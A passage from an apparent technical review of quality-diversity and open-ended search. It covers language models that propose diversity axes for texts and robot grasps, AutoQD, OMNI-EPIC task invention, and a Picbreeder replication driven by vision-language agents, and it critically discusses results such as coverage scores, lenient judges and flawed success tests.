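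The idea took some time to spread. *Improving Structural Diversity of Blackbox LLMs via Chain-of-Specification Prompting* (2024) still had the user define how texts should differ, but suggested that a strong model might do it instead. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) tried Bradley and colleagues' method on images and found that naming suitable axes was a burden on the user, and that the judge's ratings were too coarse and inconsistent to guide the search. *TreeSynth* (2025), a method for producing varied training data, has one model write sample texts and another find the dimension that divides them best. It then splits the space of possible texts along that dimension and repeats the procedure within each part. The models will probably overlook any dimension along which the samples don't already vary.

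The best evidence so far comes from *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026). In its "Keyword" method, a model names four axes for each request and eight values for each axis, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. The program selects 20 combinations that differ on as many axes as possible, and the model writes one text for each. The paper compares this with free outlines, where the model writes 20 short keyword lists in one go and must make them as different as it can, without fixed axes.

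They tested both methods with four language models on five kinds of task, including stories, poems and arguments. The table shows the story results for two of the models. GPT-5.3 rated the quality of each text and how much each pair of texts differed, both from 1 to 10. Embedding distance is a separate measure of how different the texts are.

| Model and measure | Plain request | Model-named axes | Free outlines |
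|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: rated difference | 4.96 | 6.16 | 8.71 |
| GPT-5-mini: embedding distance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini: quality | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.73 |
| Qwen3-4B: rated difference | 1.89 | 5.74 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-4B: embedding distance | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B: quality | 7.10 | 8.19 | 8.04 |

Both methods made the stories more varied without making them worse. The proposed axes helped the small model Qwen3-4B a great deal. For GPT-5-mini, the improvement was clear according to the judge but barely showed in the embeddings. Zhang, Xin and Zhong also forced the 20 combinations to share a value on some of the axes. The texts became more alike as more axes had a shared value, so the differences between the combinations did carry over into the texts.

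Free outlines gave more variety than named axes in nearly every test. A model that can see all its earlier outlines can make the next one different in any way, while four fixed axes limit how it can differ. But free outlines have no common scale, so a program can't use them as the grid of an archive. No human readers took part in the evaluation. One model named the differences and another confirmed that the texts were different, so it's still unknown whether people would care about those differences.

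A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) had a model list 100 themes for a recipe book and then write ten recipes for each. These recipes covered 47.0% of the space of meanings, by an embedding measure. Showing the model the titles of all its earlier recipes gave 35.1%, and repeating the request gave 13.1%. Repetition scored so low partly because Farmer had turned off the random word choice that usually makes a model's answers vary. In samples of equal size, variation was still spread over slightly more dimensions among 168 recipes by people than among the model's themed recipes. Farmer did not measure the quality of the recipes.

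In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a quality-diversity (QD) score 41.4% higher than Bradley and colleagues' method, but they chose the writing axes themselves: sentiment, formality and readability, along with two computed from embeddings. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), another recent quality-diversity search for text, uses no named axes. It collects reasons for recommending a book or a company, and a judge compares each recommendation with its three nearest neighbors in the archive to decide whether it is new.

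Bradley and colleagues proposed having a model name the axes of an archive and then searching for texts to fill it. None of these systems does this, but in robotics, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model to write the axes for a search.

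## Letting a language model write the axes for a robot

A robot that knows only one way to pick up a mug fails when someone asks it to use the handle or leaves a bottle in its way. A quality-diversity search can give it many grasps to choose from. But for each new task, an expert normally has to write the code that defines success, quality and the diversity axes.

In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux had GPT-4o write this code from a short description of the task, such as "Grasp the mug". GPT-4o is used only before the search starts and rates none of the results, unlike the language models in the story experiments, which rated every text.

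### What GPT-4o writes

For each task, GPT-4o writes four kinds of code:

- **One test of success.** Garrabé and colleagues considered this fairly easy to get right, so they asked for only one.
- **Three measures of quality.** For the mug, these were the mug's height, the gripper's closeness to the mug, and whether the two were touching, each averaged over the whole attempt. The program runs a short search with each measure and continues with the one that produces the most successes.
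- **Four moments.** For the mug, these were the start of the attempt, the gripper's first contact with the mug, the first step at which the mug no longer touches the table, and the end.
- **Four quantities to measure.** These were the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and a record of whether the mug was touching the gripper and the floor.

The program then combines each moment with each quantity, which gives 16 ways to tell attempts apart, such as by the gripper's orientation at the end. A position is three numbers, so one combination can supply three axes.

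The split into moments and quantities makes the problem manageable. An axis could be any function of the full recording of an attempt, but there are far too many such functions to explore. Garrabé and colleagues allow only functions of the form g(h(recording)), where h picks out one moment and g returns a quantity at that moment. Eight short pieces of code yield 16 combinations. With this restriction, GPT-4o can't propose an axis that depends on several moments, such as the total distance the gripper travels.

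GPT-4o names all four moments in one answer and all four quantities in another, to avoid repeats. Asking the same question four times would have produced nearly the same answer each time, because the researchers had turned off random word choice.

They asked for so many combinations because they didn't trust GPT-4o to find the best one. In their experience, a language model can easily suggest an axis that seems relevant, but it lacks the expert knowledge to pick one that both guides the search and yields useful variety. Some combinations are bound to be useless. The mug's starting position, for example, is presumably the same in every attempt.

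### One grid for each combination

The search is a version of MAP-Elites that prefers successful attempts as parents. It keeps a separate grid for each of the 16 combinations, and each new attempt competes in every grid. To produce the next batch, the program picks parents from each grid, pools them, and makes altered copies.

One grid can therefore keep an attempt that another discards. Suppose two grasps touch the mug at the same spot but end with the gripper tilted differently. A grid based on the point of contact keeps only the better one, while a grid based on the gripper's final orientation keeps both.

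People still decided what an attempt could look like. The gripper starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre cube around the object, closes, and then moves 5 to 20 centimetres in a straight line, never downward. People also chose which simulator measurements GPT-4o could use.

### How the robot did

Garrabé and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: grasping a mug, opening a drawer by at least 10 centimetres, turning on a hot-water tap, and sliding a mug at least 5 centimetres across a table. They compared it with three other searches that made the same number of attempts. One used a success test, quality measure and axes written by an expert. Another used a single set written by GPT-4o. The third was an ordinary genetic algorithm, which has no diversity axes.

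The table shows how many cells of the expert's grid each method filled with successful attempts, with the total number of successes in that method's collection in brackets. All numbers are averages of five runs. An attempt counted as a success if it passed an expert's test.

| Task, and the expert's axes | Expert's code | GPT-4o, one set | GPT-4o, 16 combinations | No axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
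| Grasp the mug: gripper position at first contact | 6 (6) | 141 (145) | 376 (403) | 0 (0) |
| Open the drawer: gripper position at the start | 113 (113) | 97 (110) | 334 (2,720) | 1 (1) |
| Turn on the tap: how far it is open at the end | 85 (85) | 85 (7,932) | 85 (13,492) | 85 (526) |
| Slide the mug: mug position at the end | 110 (110) | 138 (4,028) | 141 (85,518) | 9 (455) |

The totals in brackets make the 16 combinations look better than they are. A search with only the expert's grid keeps one attempt per cell, so its total can't exceed its coverage, while a search with 16 grids can keep many more attempts. Coverage is the fairer comparison. On coverage, the 16 combinations did much better than the expert's code on the mug and the drawer, somewhat better on sliding, and equally well on the tap, where every method filled the grid. The mug results varied a lot between runs, with a standard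 deviation of 181 cells.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from GPT-4o's choice of axes and how much from having many grids. With one grid each, GPT-4o's code did far better than the expert's on the mug and slightly worse on the drawer. Garrabé and colleagues didn't test an expert-designed search with 16 grids, because there was no established practice for designing one.

GPT-4o's combinations for the mug also include the gripper's position at first contact, which the expert chose. The search therefore had the expert's grid and 15 others.

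The prompt came close to suggesting it. Its examples of useful moments are the beginning, the end and the first contact, and its example of a quantity is the position of the gripper or object. Combining these examples is enough to produce the expert's axes for three of the four tasks, all except the tap. The researchers used the same wording for every task, so they didn't tailor it to the mug, but it did give the model some of their experience of which axes work.

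### Axes that drive a search and axes that describe its results

The expert's axes may have done so badly on the mug because an axis can be good at recording variety and bad at leading a search to its goal, as Pugh and colleagues' mazes had already shown. In *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023) distinguish driving axes, which help the search discover solutions, from describing axes, which tell solutions apart. They cite earlier work on a robot that throws a ball. The ball's final position drove the search toward new throws, while the gripper's orientation halfway through the throw described different ways of throwing to the same place.

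The place where the gripper first touches a mug describes a grasp well, but many random attempts never touch the mug and so have no position on this axis. Huber and colleagues call such an axis sparse. Early in a search, nearly every attempt misses, and a sparse axis provides no way to distinguish one miss from another.

The gripper's position at the end of an attempt, by contrast, always has a value. A grid based on it fills quickly with varied attempts, and altered copies of these are more likely to produce a first grasp. Garrabé and colleagues attribute their result to GPT-4o's tendency to write driving axes, while the experts had mostly written describing ones. A search with several grids can use both kinds, with driving axes to produce successes and describing axes to preserve the variety among them.

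The expert's axes may just need more time. The searches ran for only 50 generations, and Garrabé and colleagues expect that in longer runs the expert's version would cover more of its own grid than the version with GPT-4o's axes. Earlier results from Huber and colleagues make this plausible. With the gripper's position at first contact as their only measure of variety, they found large collections of grasps for two kinds of robot hand. They too used a version of MAP-Elites that prefers successful parents.

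The coverage figures also measure only the kinds of variety that experts had already specified. The 85,518 ways of sliding the mug fall into 141 cells of the expert's grid. The rest of the variety lies along GPT-4o's other axes, and nobody tested whether it was useful. No experiment had the robot grasp the handle or reach around an obstacle, though handling such requests was the reason for wanting a varied collection.

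### Computing axes from behavior

A program can also work out the axes without a language model, from recordings of what the robot does. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) tests an early system of this kind, AURORA, on three simulated robots. A neural network learns to compress the robot's sensor data into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the data, and these numbers become the axes. As the search finds new behaviors, AURORA retrains the network on them and recalculates every position in the archive.

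One robot had six legs, and its sensor data was a picture taken from above. The hand-written axes recorded only where the robot ended up. AURORA covered nearly as many end positions as a search that used these axes directly, and it found more variety in final posture. In some runs, the robot learned to roll onto its back without being told to. The picture showed the robot's posture and location, so the network had information that the hand-written axes left out.

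AURORA's axes preserve whatever helps to reconstruct the data, which need not be what distinguishes one behavior from another. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compare behaviors more directly, by how often each controller brings the robot into each state and what it does there. Unlike the grid in *Evolution through Large Models*, AutoQD can tell a hopping robot from a crawling one of the same build, because the two spend their time in different postures. The method works as follows:

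1. **Record.** Run each controller five times. At every step t, write down the robot's state and the command to its motors as one list of numbers, xₜ.
2. **Summarize.** Turn each xₜ into 100 new numbers of the form √(2/100) · cos(wᵢ·xₜ + bᵢ), where the program draws the wᵢ and bᵢ at random once and then keeps them fixed. Add these up over the run, giving step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ with γ = 0.999, so that later steps count slightly less. Average the result over the five runs.
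3. **Find the axes.** Among the summaries of all controllers in the archive, find the four directions in which they vary most. Better controllers count more in this calculation.
4. **Search.** Use the four directions as axes, with 10 intervals each, and recompute them five times during the search.

Two different behaviors could have the same average on any single cosine, but they are unlikely to match on all 100. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two controllers' summaries approximates a standard measure of how differently the controllers distribute their time over states and commands. The error shrinks with more runs and longer summaries.

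They tested AutoQD on six simulated robots and scored every collection on axes written by people. For most robots, these axes were the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The table gives QD scores in units of 10,000, averaged over three runs. The AURORA column shows the better of two versions.

| Robot | Hand-written axes | AURORA | AutoQD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 182.6 | 19.2 | 361.4 |
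| HalfCheetah | 24.9 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Hopper | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Swimmer | 11.1 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.1 |

AutoQD had the highest score for every robot, even though the scores measured variety along the hand-written axes. Some of its lead probably comes from the size of the grids. BipedalWalker has two feet and therefore two hand-written axes, which are divided into 10 intervals each, so a search on them has 100 cells and can keep at most 100 controllers. AutoQD's four axes give it 10,000 cells. Its results filled 332 cells in the final scoring, so the scoring grid must have been finer than the one used in the search on hand-written axes. The result for Ant is more convincing because Ant has four feet, which gave the search on hand-written axes 10,000 cells too, and AutoQD still scored twice as high.

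*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reported that AURORA's axes performed only slightly worse than hand-written ones. AURORA's results in the table roughly match this for some robots, but not at all for Ant.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also ran a test that didn't depend on anyone's axes. They changed BipedalWalker's mass and the friction of the ground, then looked for the controller that performed best in each collection. AutoQD's collection did best in both cases, though AURORA's came close.

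### What people still choose

AutoQD and AURORA need no model trained on human writing, but people still choose the robot, the simulator, the sensors and the measure of quality. A program can't find variety in something its sensors don't record. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) applied learned axes to a real four-legged robot, which practiced for five hours. They report that choosing the inputs took careful engineering and knowledge of the task. If they had left out the joints of the rear legs, for example, the robot would probably have learned less varied movements with those legs. They also defined by hand which states were safe, because a robot looking for varied behaviors could discover different ways to fall over.

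*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses a foundation model trained on movement instead of text to generate candidate behaviors, but people still supply the axes.

Computed axes can reveal differences that nobody thought to name, such as the robot on its back. But the greatest variation in the data isn't always the most useful. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AutoQD found many ways of sliding slowly along the ground with tiny joint movements. For Walker2d, it concentrated on the feet and missed gaits in which the robot lifts its whole leg. A language model can take the purpose of a task into account. GPT-4o, for example, chose the moment when the mug leaves the table, which makes sense only if the goal is to pick the mug up. A person can also read the model's code and change an axis that seems pointless.

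AutoQD's axes are mixtures of 100 random cosines and have no obvious meaning. To see what behaviors AutoQD had found, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had the program select ten good controllers that lay far apart on the axes. They then watched the robots move and picked the controllers whose movements looked most different to them. For BipedalWalker, these included a smooth hop, a walk with long steps, and a crawl in which the robot sits on its back leg and pulls itself along with the front one.

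## OMNI-EPIC: a model invents tasks and judges whether they are new

AutoQD found gaits that nobody had named, but people still chose its task, which was walking. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to choose the tasks too. It has no fixed list of tasks and no diversity axes. One model proposes a task in words and programs a simulated world where a robot can practice it (EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code"). A second model then judges whether the task is interestingly new.

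Because the models write ordinary Python code, such a system could in principle create any world that a computer can simulate. In the experiments, it wrote code for only one physics simulator. The robot was usually a simulated R2-D2 that could drive forward or backward, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing.

### How one task passes through the loop

The archive starts with three tasks that the researchers described: crossing a bridge with gaps, painted in the colors of the pride flag, climbing a staircase, and kicking a ball into a goal. In one run, the robot had learned to cross this bridge and another, invented by the model, whose segments rise and fall. The system then combined the two in a rainbow bridge with both gaps and moving segments. Every new task goes through these steps:

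1. **Retrieve.** The program picks a task from the archive at random. It compares embeddings to find the most similar tasks, five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed to learn.
2. **Propose.** Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, reads these tasks and describes a new one. The prompt asks for something the robot can learn at its current level and that is novel, creative or "useful according to humans". For the rainbow bridge, it proposed six colored segments, each 3 metres long, with gaps of 1 metre, half as wide as in the original.
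3. **Write the code.** The same model programs the world, the rewards and a test of success. If the program crashes, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times. On the rainbow bridge, the robot earns rewards for staying on and for getting closer to the far platform. After t seconds, segment i (counted from 0 to 5) is at a height of sin(π(t + i/3)) metres. The segments therefore move in a wave, and neighbors never differ in height by more than a metre.
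4. **Judge.** GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the program discards it.
5. **Train.** A neural network practices the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts as a copy of the network that mastered the most similar task, in this case the bridge with moving segments.
6. **Test.** The program runs the success test from step 3.
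7. **Store or revise.** A learned task goes into the archive. If the robot fails, the model revises the task once, for example by changing the rewards or simplifying the world. If the robot fails again, the program stores the task as a failure, so that later proposals can avoid the same difficulty.

The robot did learn to cross the rainbow bridge. Starting from a copy also helps in general. In tests on 25 tasks, robots that started this way learned a median of 63% of the tasks, compared with 37% for robots that started from scratch.

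The judge's instructions in step 4 are lenient. A task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: being novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful to people, or not too easy for the robot. A harder copy of an old task could pass just because it is not too easy.

### Two hundred tasks without training

Training a robot on every task is slow, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the loop for 200 iterations without any training and assumed that the robot would have learned every task. The tasks fell into several loose groups, such as kicking balls into goals, often past moving obstacles, pushing or delivering objects to a target, and traveling over platforms and rough ground. The examples the researchers picked by hand include clearing a construction site, setting and clearing tables in a busy restaurant, sorting items from a conveyor belt, rescuing a person from a two-story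 building, and surviving a game of dodgeball.

Several of these look impossible for the robot. According to the published prompt, it can't pick up, carry or stack objects, but the restaurant task requires neat stacks of dishes, and another task has a ball that is too heavy to push all the way and must be lifted. With training, such tasks would probably have entered the archive as failures, but here they entered as successes and served as examples for later proposals.

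The construction site is also much simpler in code than in words. The description mentions a bulldozer, an excavator and three kinds of debris that the robot must pick up and sort into bins. In the program, the bulldozer is a yellow box and the excavator is a sphere, each moving along a fixed path. A piece of debris counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the debris touches the right bin. The robot's task is therefore to push boxes around, and much of what makes it sound new exists only in the description. The judge sees both the description and the code, so an appealing description could make a familiar physical problem seem more interesting.

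### Runs with training

Faldor and colleagues did five shorter runs in which the robot actually practiced. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting.

The model adjusted its proposals in response to these results. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms no longer involved pushing anything across them. When the robot couldn't get through an obstacle course, the model wrote an easier one with fewer obstacles. OMNI used a formula for learning progress to find tasks of the right difficulty. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model estimates the difficulty from the examples of past successes and failures.

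Changing the information that the model receives made the system much worse. Each row of the table shows one run.

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive, not by similarity | 5 |
| No examples of failed tasks | 7 |
| No request for tasks that the robot can learn | 0 |

In the last version, the prompt still asked the model for interesting tasks, but the robot learned none of them. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the new prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which probably made the tasks harder. But it suggests that choosing interesting tasks is of little use for training unless something also keeps them easy enough for the robot to learn.

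### What the 50 people checked

All these counts depend on success tests that a language model wrote, and some of the tests don't match the task descriptions. In one task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box, and jump to the top of the wall. The test only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, so the robot could pass by driving into it. The test for the rainbow bridge is too strict, because it uses the thickness of the far platform where the width would make more sense. The robot has to come within 25 centimetres of the middle of a platform 3 metres wide.

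Faldor and colleagues had tried using vision-language models to watch the robot and decide whether it had succeeded, but found the models of 2024 too inaccurate. To check the written tests, they showed 50 people the task descriptions and videos of the robot, and asked whether it had completed each task. The answers agreed with the tests in 72.7% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust the number of learned tasks. Nobody asked the participants whether the tasks were interesting or new, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree with the judge about that.

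### A judge that grades its own search

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions to find out what the archive and the focus on interesting tasks contribute. One version had no archive, and the other kept the archive but did not ask for interesting tasks or use the judge.

OMNI-EPIC measures progress with a score called ANNECS-OMNI. It extends an older score, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), which counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the robot when they first appear and that the system eventually solves. Despite its name, ANNECS doesn't check whether a task is novel. ANNECS-OMNI adds the condition that a foundation model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved.

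The full system scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than either reduced version, over five runs each. But as with the QD scores for stories, similar judgments both guided the search and graded it. The full system scored exactly the same on ANNECS-OMNI as on ANNECS, so the extra condition excluded none of its tasks.

The older score is better evidence because it doesn't involve a judge of what is interesting. The full system also did significantly better on it, so its advantage doesn't come only from grading itself. The score kept rising until the end of the runs, which Faldor and colleagues call a "new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms. But these runs produced a few dozen tasks at most, so they are weak evidence of whether the system would keep inventing tasks for long.

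OMNI-EPIC also measured the variety of tasks in the long runs without training. It embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions along which they varied most, divided this plane into a 50-by-50 grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version, with a reported p < 0.05. The statistical evidence can't get much stronger with only three runs per method, because even if two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three of the second in one case out of 20. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were in the same direction but not always significant.

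This measure doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, but its embeddings also come from a model that learned from human text. A restaurant and a construction site may fall into different cells because people write about them differently, even if the robot pushes boxes in both. AutoQD compared what robots did, and a similar comparison here could have shown whether the new tasks led to new behavior.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the judge and the request for interesting tasks each contributed, since the reduced version lacked both. In the detailed run with training, the judge rejected only one proposal, so the request probably mattered more there.

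### Familiar themes or new inventions

Almost everything the system invented is recognizable from human life: sports, deliveries, restaurants, rescues and obstacle courses. The simplest explanation is that the model recombined themes from its training data. The prompt encouraged this by suggesting real-world tasks and video games as inspiration.

Faldor and colleagues point out that the tasks became very different from the three they started with. None of those three contained moving objects, but the system later produced moving platforms, buttons and levers. However, when the model proposed tasks, it was also given several example programs that the researchers had written. One has a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button, and another has a door that opens with a lever. At least some of the ideas in the generated tasks may therefore have come from the examples.

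There are also reasons to think the environments are new. Faldor and colleagues searched online and did not find the same ones, and a new combination of familiar parts can still be an invention. But the search is a weak test, because a restaurant with four tables, two doors and cylinders for patrons is unlikely to exist online in exactly that form, whether or not the idea behind it is new.

They also argue that the system would be useful even if its tasks did resemble its training data. This is clearly true for one use they suggest, a game in which a person steers the robot through an endless supply of new levels, since human players would presumably want levels that suit human taste.

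OMNI-EPIC suggests that a growing archive could eventually take the system beyond human data. Each new task builds on earlier ones, so after many thousands of steps the models might be inventing and judging tasks unlike anything people have written about. The paper leaves this possibility to future research. Its longest run had 200 iterations, and the final tasks still included dodgeball and jumping over gaps.

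One reason for doubt is that the judge doesn't learn from the archive. As the archive grows, the ten tasks shown alongside a new one change, but the judge's standard for a worthwhile task stays fixed after training. That may be enough to recognize repetition among unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't resolve Herrmann and Schmidhuber's doubt that such a judge can spot dead ends among them.

### Later systems that ask for something interestingly new

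The same loop works for tasks unrelated to robots. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used it to find out what language models can do. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks and tests another model on them. The scientist then decides whether each task is "interestingly new" compared with its nearest neighbors in the archive. Lu and colleagues also point to related work in which models invent designs for AI agents.

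With GPT-4o as both scientist and test subject, 1,330 of 5,000 proposals passed the filter. They ranged from logic puzzles and code to legal questions, and some uncovered odd failures, such as getting a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. At the end, about a fifth of new proposals still passed, which could mean there was much left to discover or that the judge accepted proposals too easily.

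Repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the method produces a stable signature of the tested model. But GPT-4o also chose the tasks, so the signature may partly reflect what GPT-4o tends to propose and judge interesting. In a survey, people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic grading. As in the OMNI-EPIC study, they were not asked whether the tasks were interesting.

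Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, tested how much the judge contributes. Their system, AC/DC, creates a population of language models by merging existing ones and making small random changes. Meanwhile, a larger model writes harder and more varied tasks for them, and a judge rejects tasks too similar to the three nearest ones in the archive. At the end, the system selects three or eight models that complement one another. The table shows the percentage of benchmark questions that at least one of the selected models answered correctly.

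| Version | Three models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Without the judge of novelty | 60.32 | 68.63 |
| Without the filter for models that write gibberish | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Without any of the evolutionary components | 58.46 | 61.98 |

Removing the judge lowered benchmark scores by half a percentage point or less. The proposing model may have produced enough variety on its own, since it saw earlier tasks and was sometimes asked for a novel variant. Standard benchmarks may also understate the judge's value, because they cover skills that people already thought of testing and might miss any unusual skills the judge helped the models acquire.

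Dai and colleagues asked three expert reviewers to judge the novelty of 47 of the system's tasks and 49 questions from standard benchmarks. The reviewers considered 68.9% of the system's tasks unlike standard benchmarks and 37.8% creative, compared with 10.2% and 6.1% of the benchmark questions. The system clearly produced some tasks that people found original, but the reviewers did not find most of the tasks that passed its filter creative. The study didn't compare accepted tasks with rejected ones, so it can't show whether the judge picked the more creative proposals.

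Faldor and Cully have since worked on a system that has no judge of interest. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) trains an agent to play Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. A language model writes practice levels by altering earlier ones. The program uses the formula p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, to choose which level to alter. A level the agent completes half the time scores 0.25, while one it completes nine times out of ten scores 0.09.

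The agent's average score in Craftax was 17% higher than with the best earlier method, and it won some late fights that agents trained with other methods always lost. A formula for difficulty can be enough here because the game's designers have already decided what is worth achieving, and the language model only has to invent useful steps toward it.

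## Picbreeder: models replace the people who chose the images

Nobody checked whether people would have chosen the same tasks as OMNI-EPIC's models. A comparison of that kind is possible for pictures because records survive from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked, with no common goal. In *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system and had a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, choose the images.

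### How people bred the pictures

The original site opened in August 2007 and ran until about 2016. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how it worked. A visitor saw 15 images and selected one or more. The program made a new generation of 15 by altering or mixing the selected ones, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish an image when they were satisfied with it. Anyone else could then branch it, breeding new images from it while the original stayed in the archive.

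Branching let people keep evolving an image after others had grown tired. On average, a published image had gone through about 20 generations in its own session, or 151 counting its ancestors' sessions. By 2010 the site held more than 7,500 published images. One user had published over 2,500 of them, so roughly a third of the archive reflected that person's taste.

A small neural network draws each image. For every point in the picture, it receives the coordinates x and y and the distance d from the center, and returns a color. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, such as a sine or a bell curve. A node that computes sin(10d), for example, draws rings around the center. A bell curve of x draws a vertical stripe with left-right symmetry, which is a useful start for a face. To vary an image, the program changes some weights at random and sometimes adds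 a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more complicated over time.

When Secretan and colleagues replaced the visitors' choices with random ones, they got patterns with some structure but nothing recognizable. The faces, animals and landscapes in the archive therefore came from people's choices, though people often didn't plan them. The site's best-known image, a skull, descends from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who picked those pictures weren't looking for a skull.

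In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made six Picbreeder images the targets of an automatic search. They used the same algorithm but always favored whatever looked most like the target. The search never reproduced the more complex images, and it found the simpler ones only with much larger networks than the originals. Selecting for resemblance discards images that could lead to the target but don't yet look like it, such as a doughnut that could lead to a skull.

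### How the agents took over

In the replication, ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. All of them normally ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google. Each session went as follows:

1. **Branch.** The agent sees 100 images from the archive and picks one to continue, or starts from random networks. The 100 consist of 20 top-rated images, 20 of the best new ones, 20 of the most branched, 20 of the latest and 20 random ones.
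2. **Select.** It sees 15 images and chooses one or more as parents of the next generation. It can also set how strongly the program alters them, or switch between color and grayscale. This continues for 20 generations.
3. **Publish.** It has to publish one image from the last generation and give it a title.

After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model with no record of the sessions rates a sample of images from the archive on a scale of 1 to 5. These ratings determine which images are shown to later agents as top-rated.

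Earle and colleagues ran each version of the system six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the results with records of 9,758 images that people had published, including each image's ancestry. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) had already used this dataset. The records are in order of publication, so researchers can compare the system's archives with the human one at the same size.

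### What the scores measure

They compared the archives on four scores:

- **Semantic recall** shows how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for ordinary objects. A model embeds the nouns and the images together. For each noun, the program finds the closest image, and it combines the results for all nouns. Earle and colleagues describe the score as a distance, which would make lower values better, but they treat higher values as better, so it must in fact be a similarity.
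- **Visual coverage** shows how far the images spread out in a space of image embeddings. The program picks 100 images that lie far apart and draws a sphere of equal size around each. The score is the smallest radius at which the spheres contain every image in the archive, so higher means more varied.
- **Semantic coverage** is the same radius, but calculated from embeddings of one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.
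- **Tree balance** shows how evenly the branching is spread over the family tree. It is low when agents keep returning to the same few images. Higher isn't always better, because random branching gives the most balanced trees.

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
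| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, 25% of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents without memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Agents that remember 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Agents that remember the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

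The default agents didn't produce a wider range of images than random choice did. They scored 0.614 on visual coverage and random choice scored 0.612, a difference well within the margin of error. They could steer toward recognizable objects, though, and on semantic recall they covered most of the distance between random choice and people.

The coverage scores probably make the agents look better than they are, because repetition barely affects the scores. An archive with a few hundred very different images and more than a thousand near-identical foxes could still have a large radius. Earle and colleagues found that the default agents filled their archives with dozens of insignificant variations on the same form, including foxes and fishbones.

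### Noise, memory and personalities

They then tried three ways of making the agents choose more like people. The first replaced some of the agents' selections with random ones, on the theory that people often choose on a whim. When a quarter of the selections were random, the images became more varied and remained about as recognizable, but a higher share made them less recognizable. The random selections did little to stop the agents from repeatedly branching the same images, and even when the archive was more varied, the model always clearly favored one image.

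The second was memory. By default, an agent sees the current step and the one before it. Agents without memory published many duplicates, but agents that remembered ten steps did even worse on two of the four scores. In several runs, the ten-step agents filled the archive with near-photorealistic images of soda can tops. In one of these runs, every image on the top-rated list was a soda can lid with a perfect average rating of 5. The same model bred the images, rated them and chose which to branch, so the system was unlikely to move away from cans once the model favored them.

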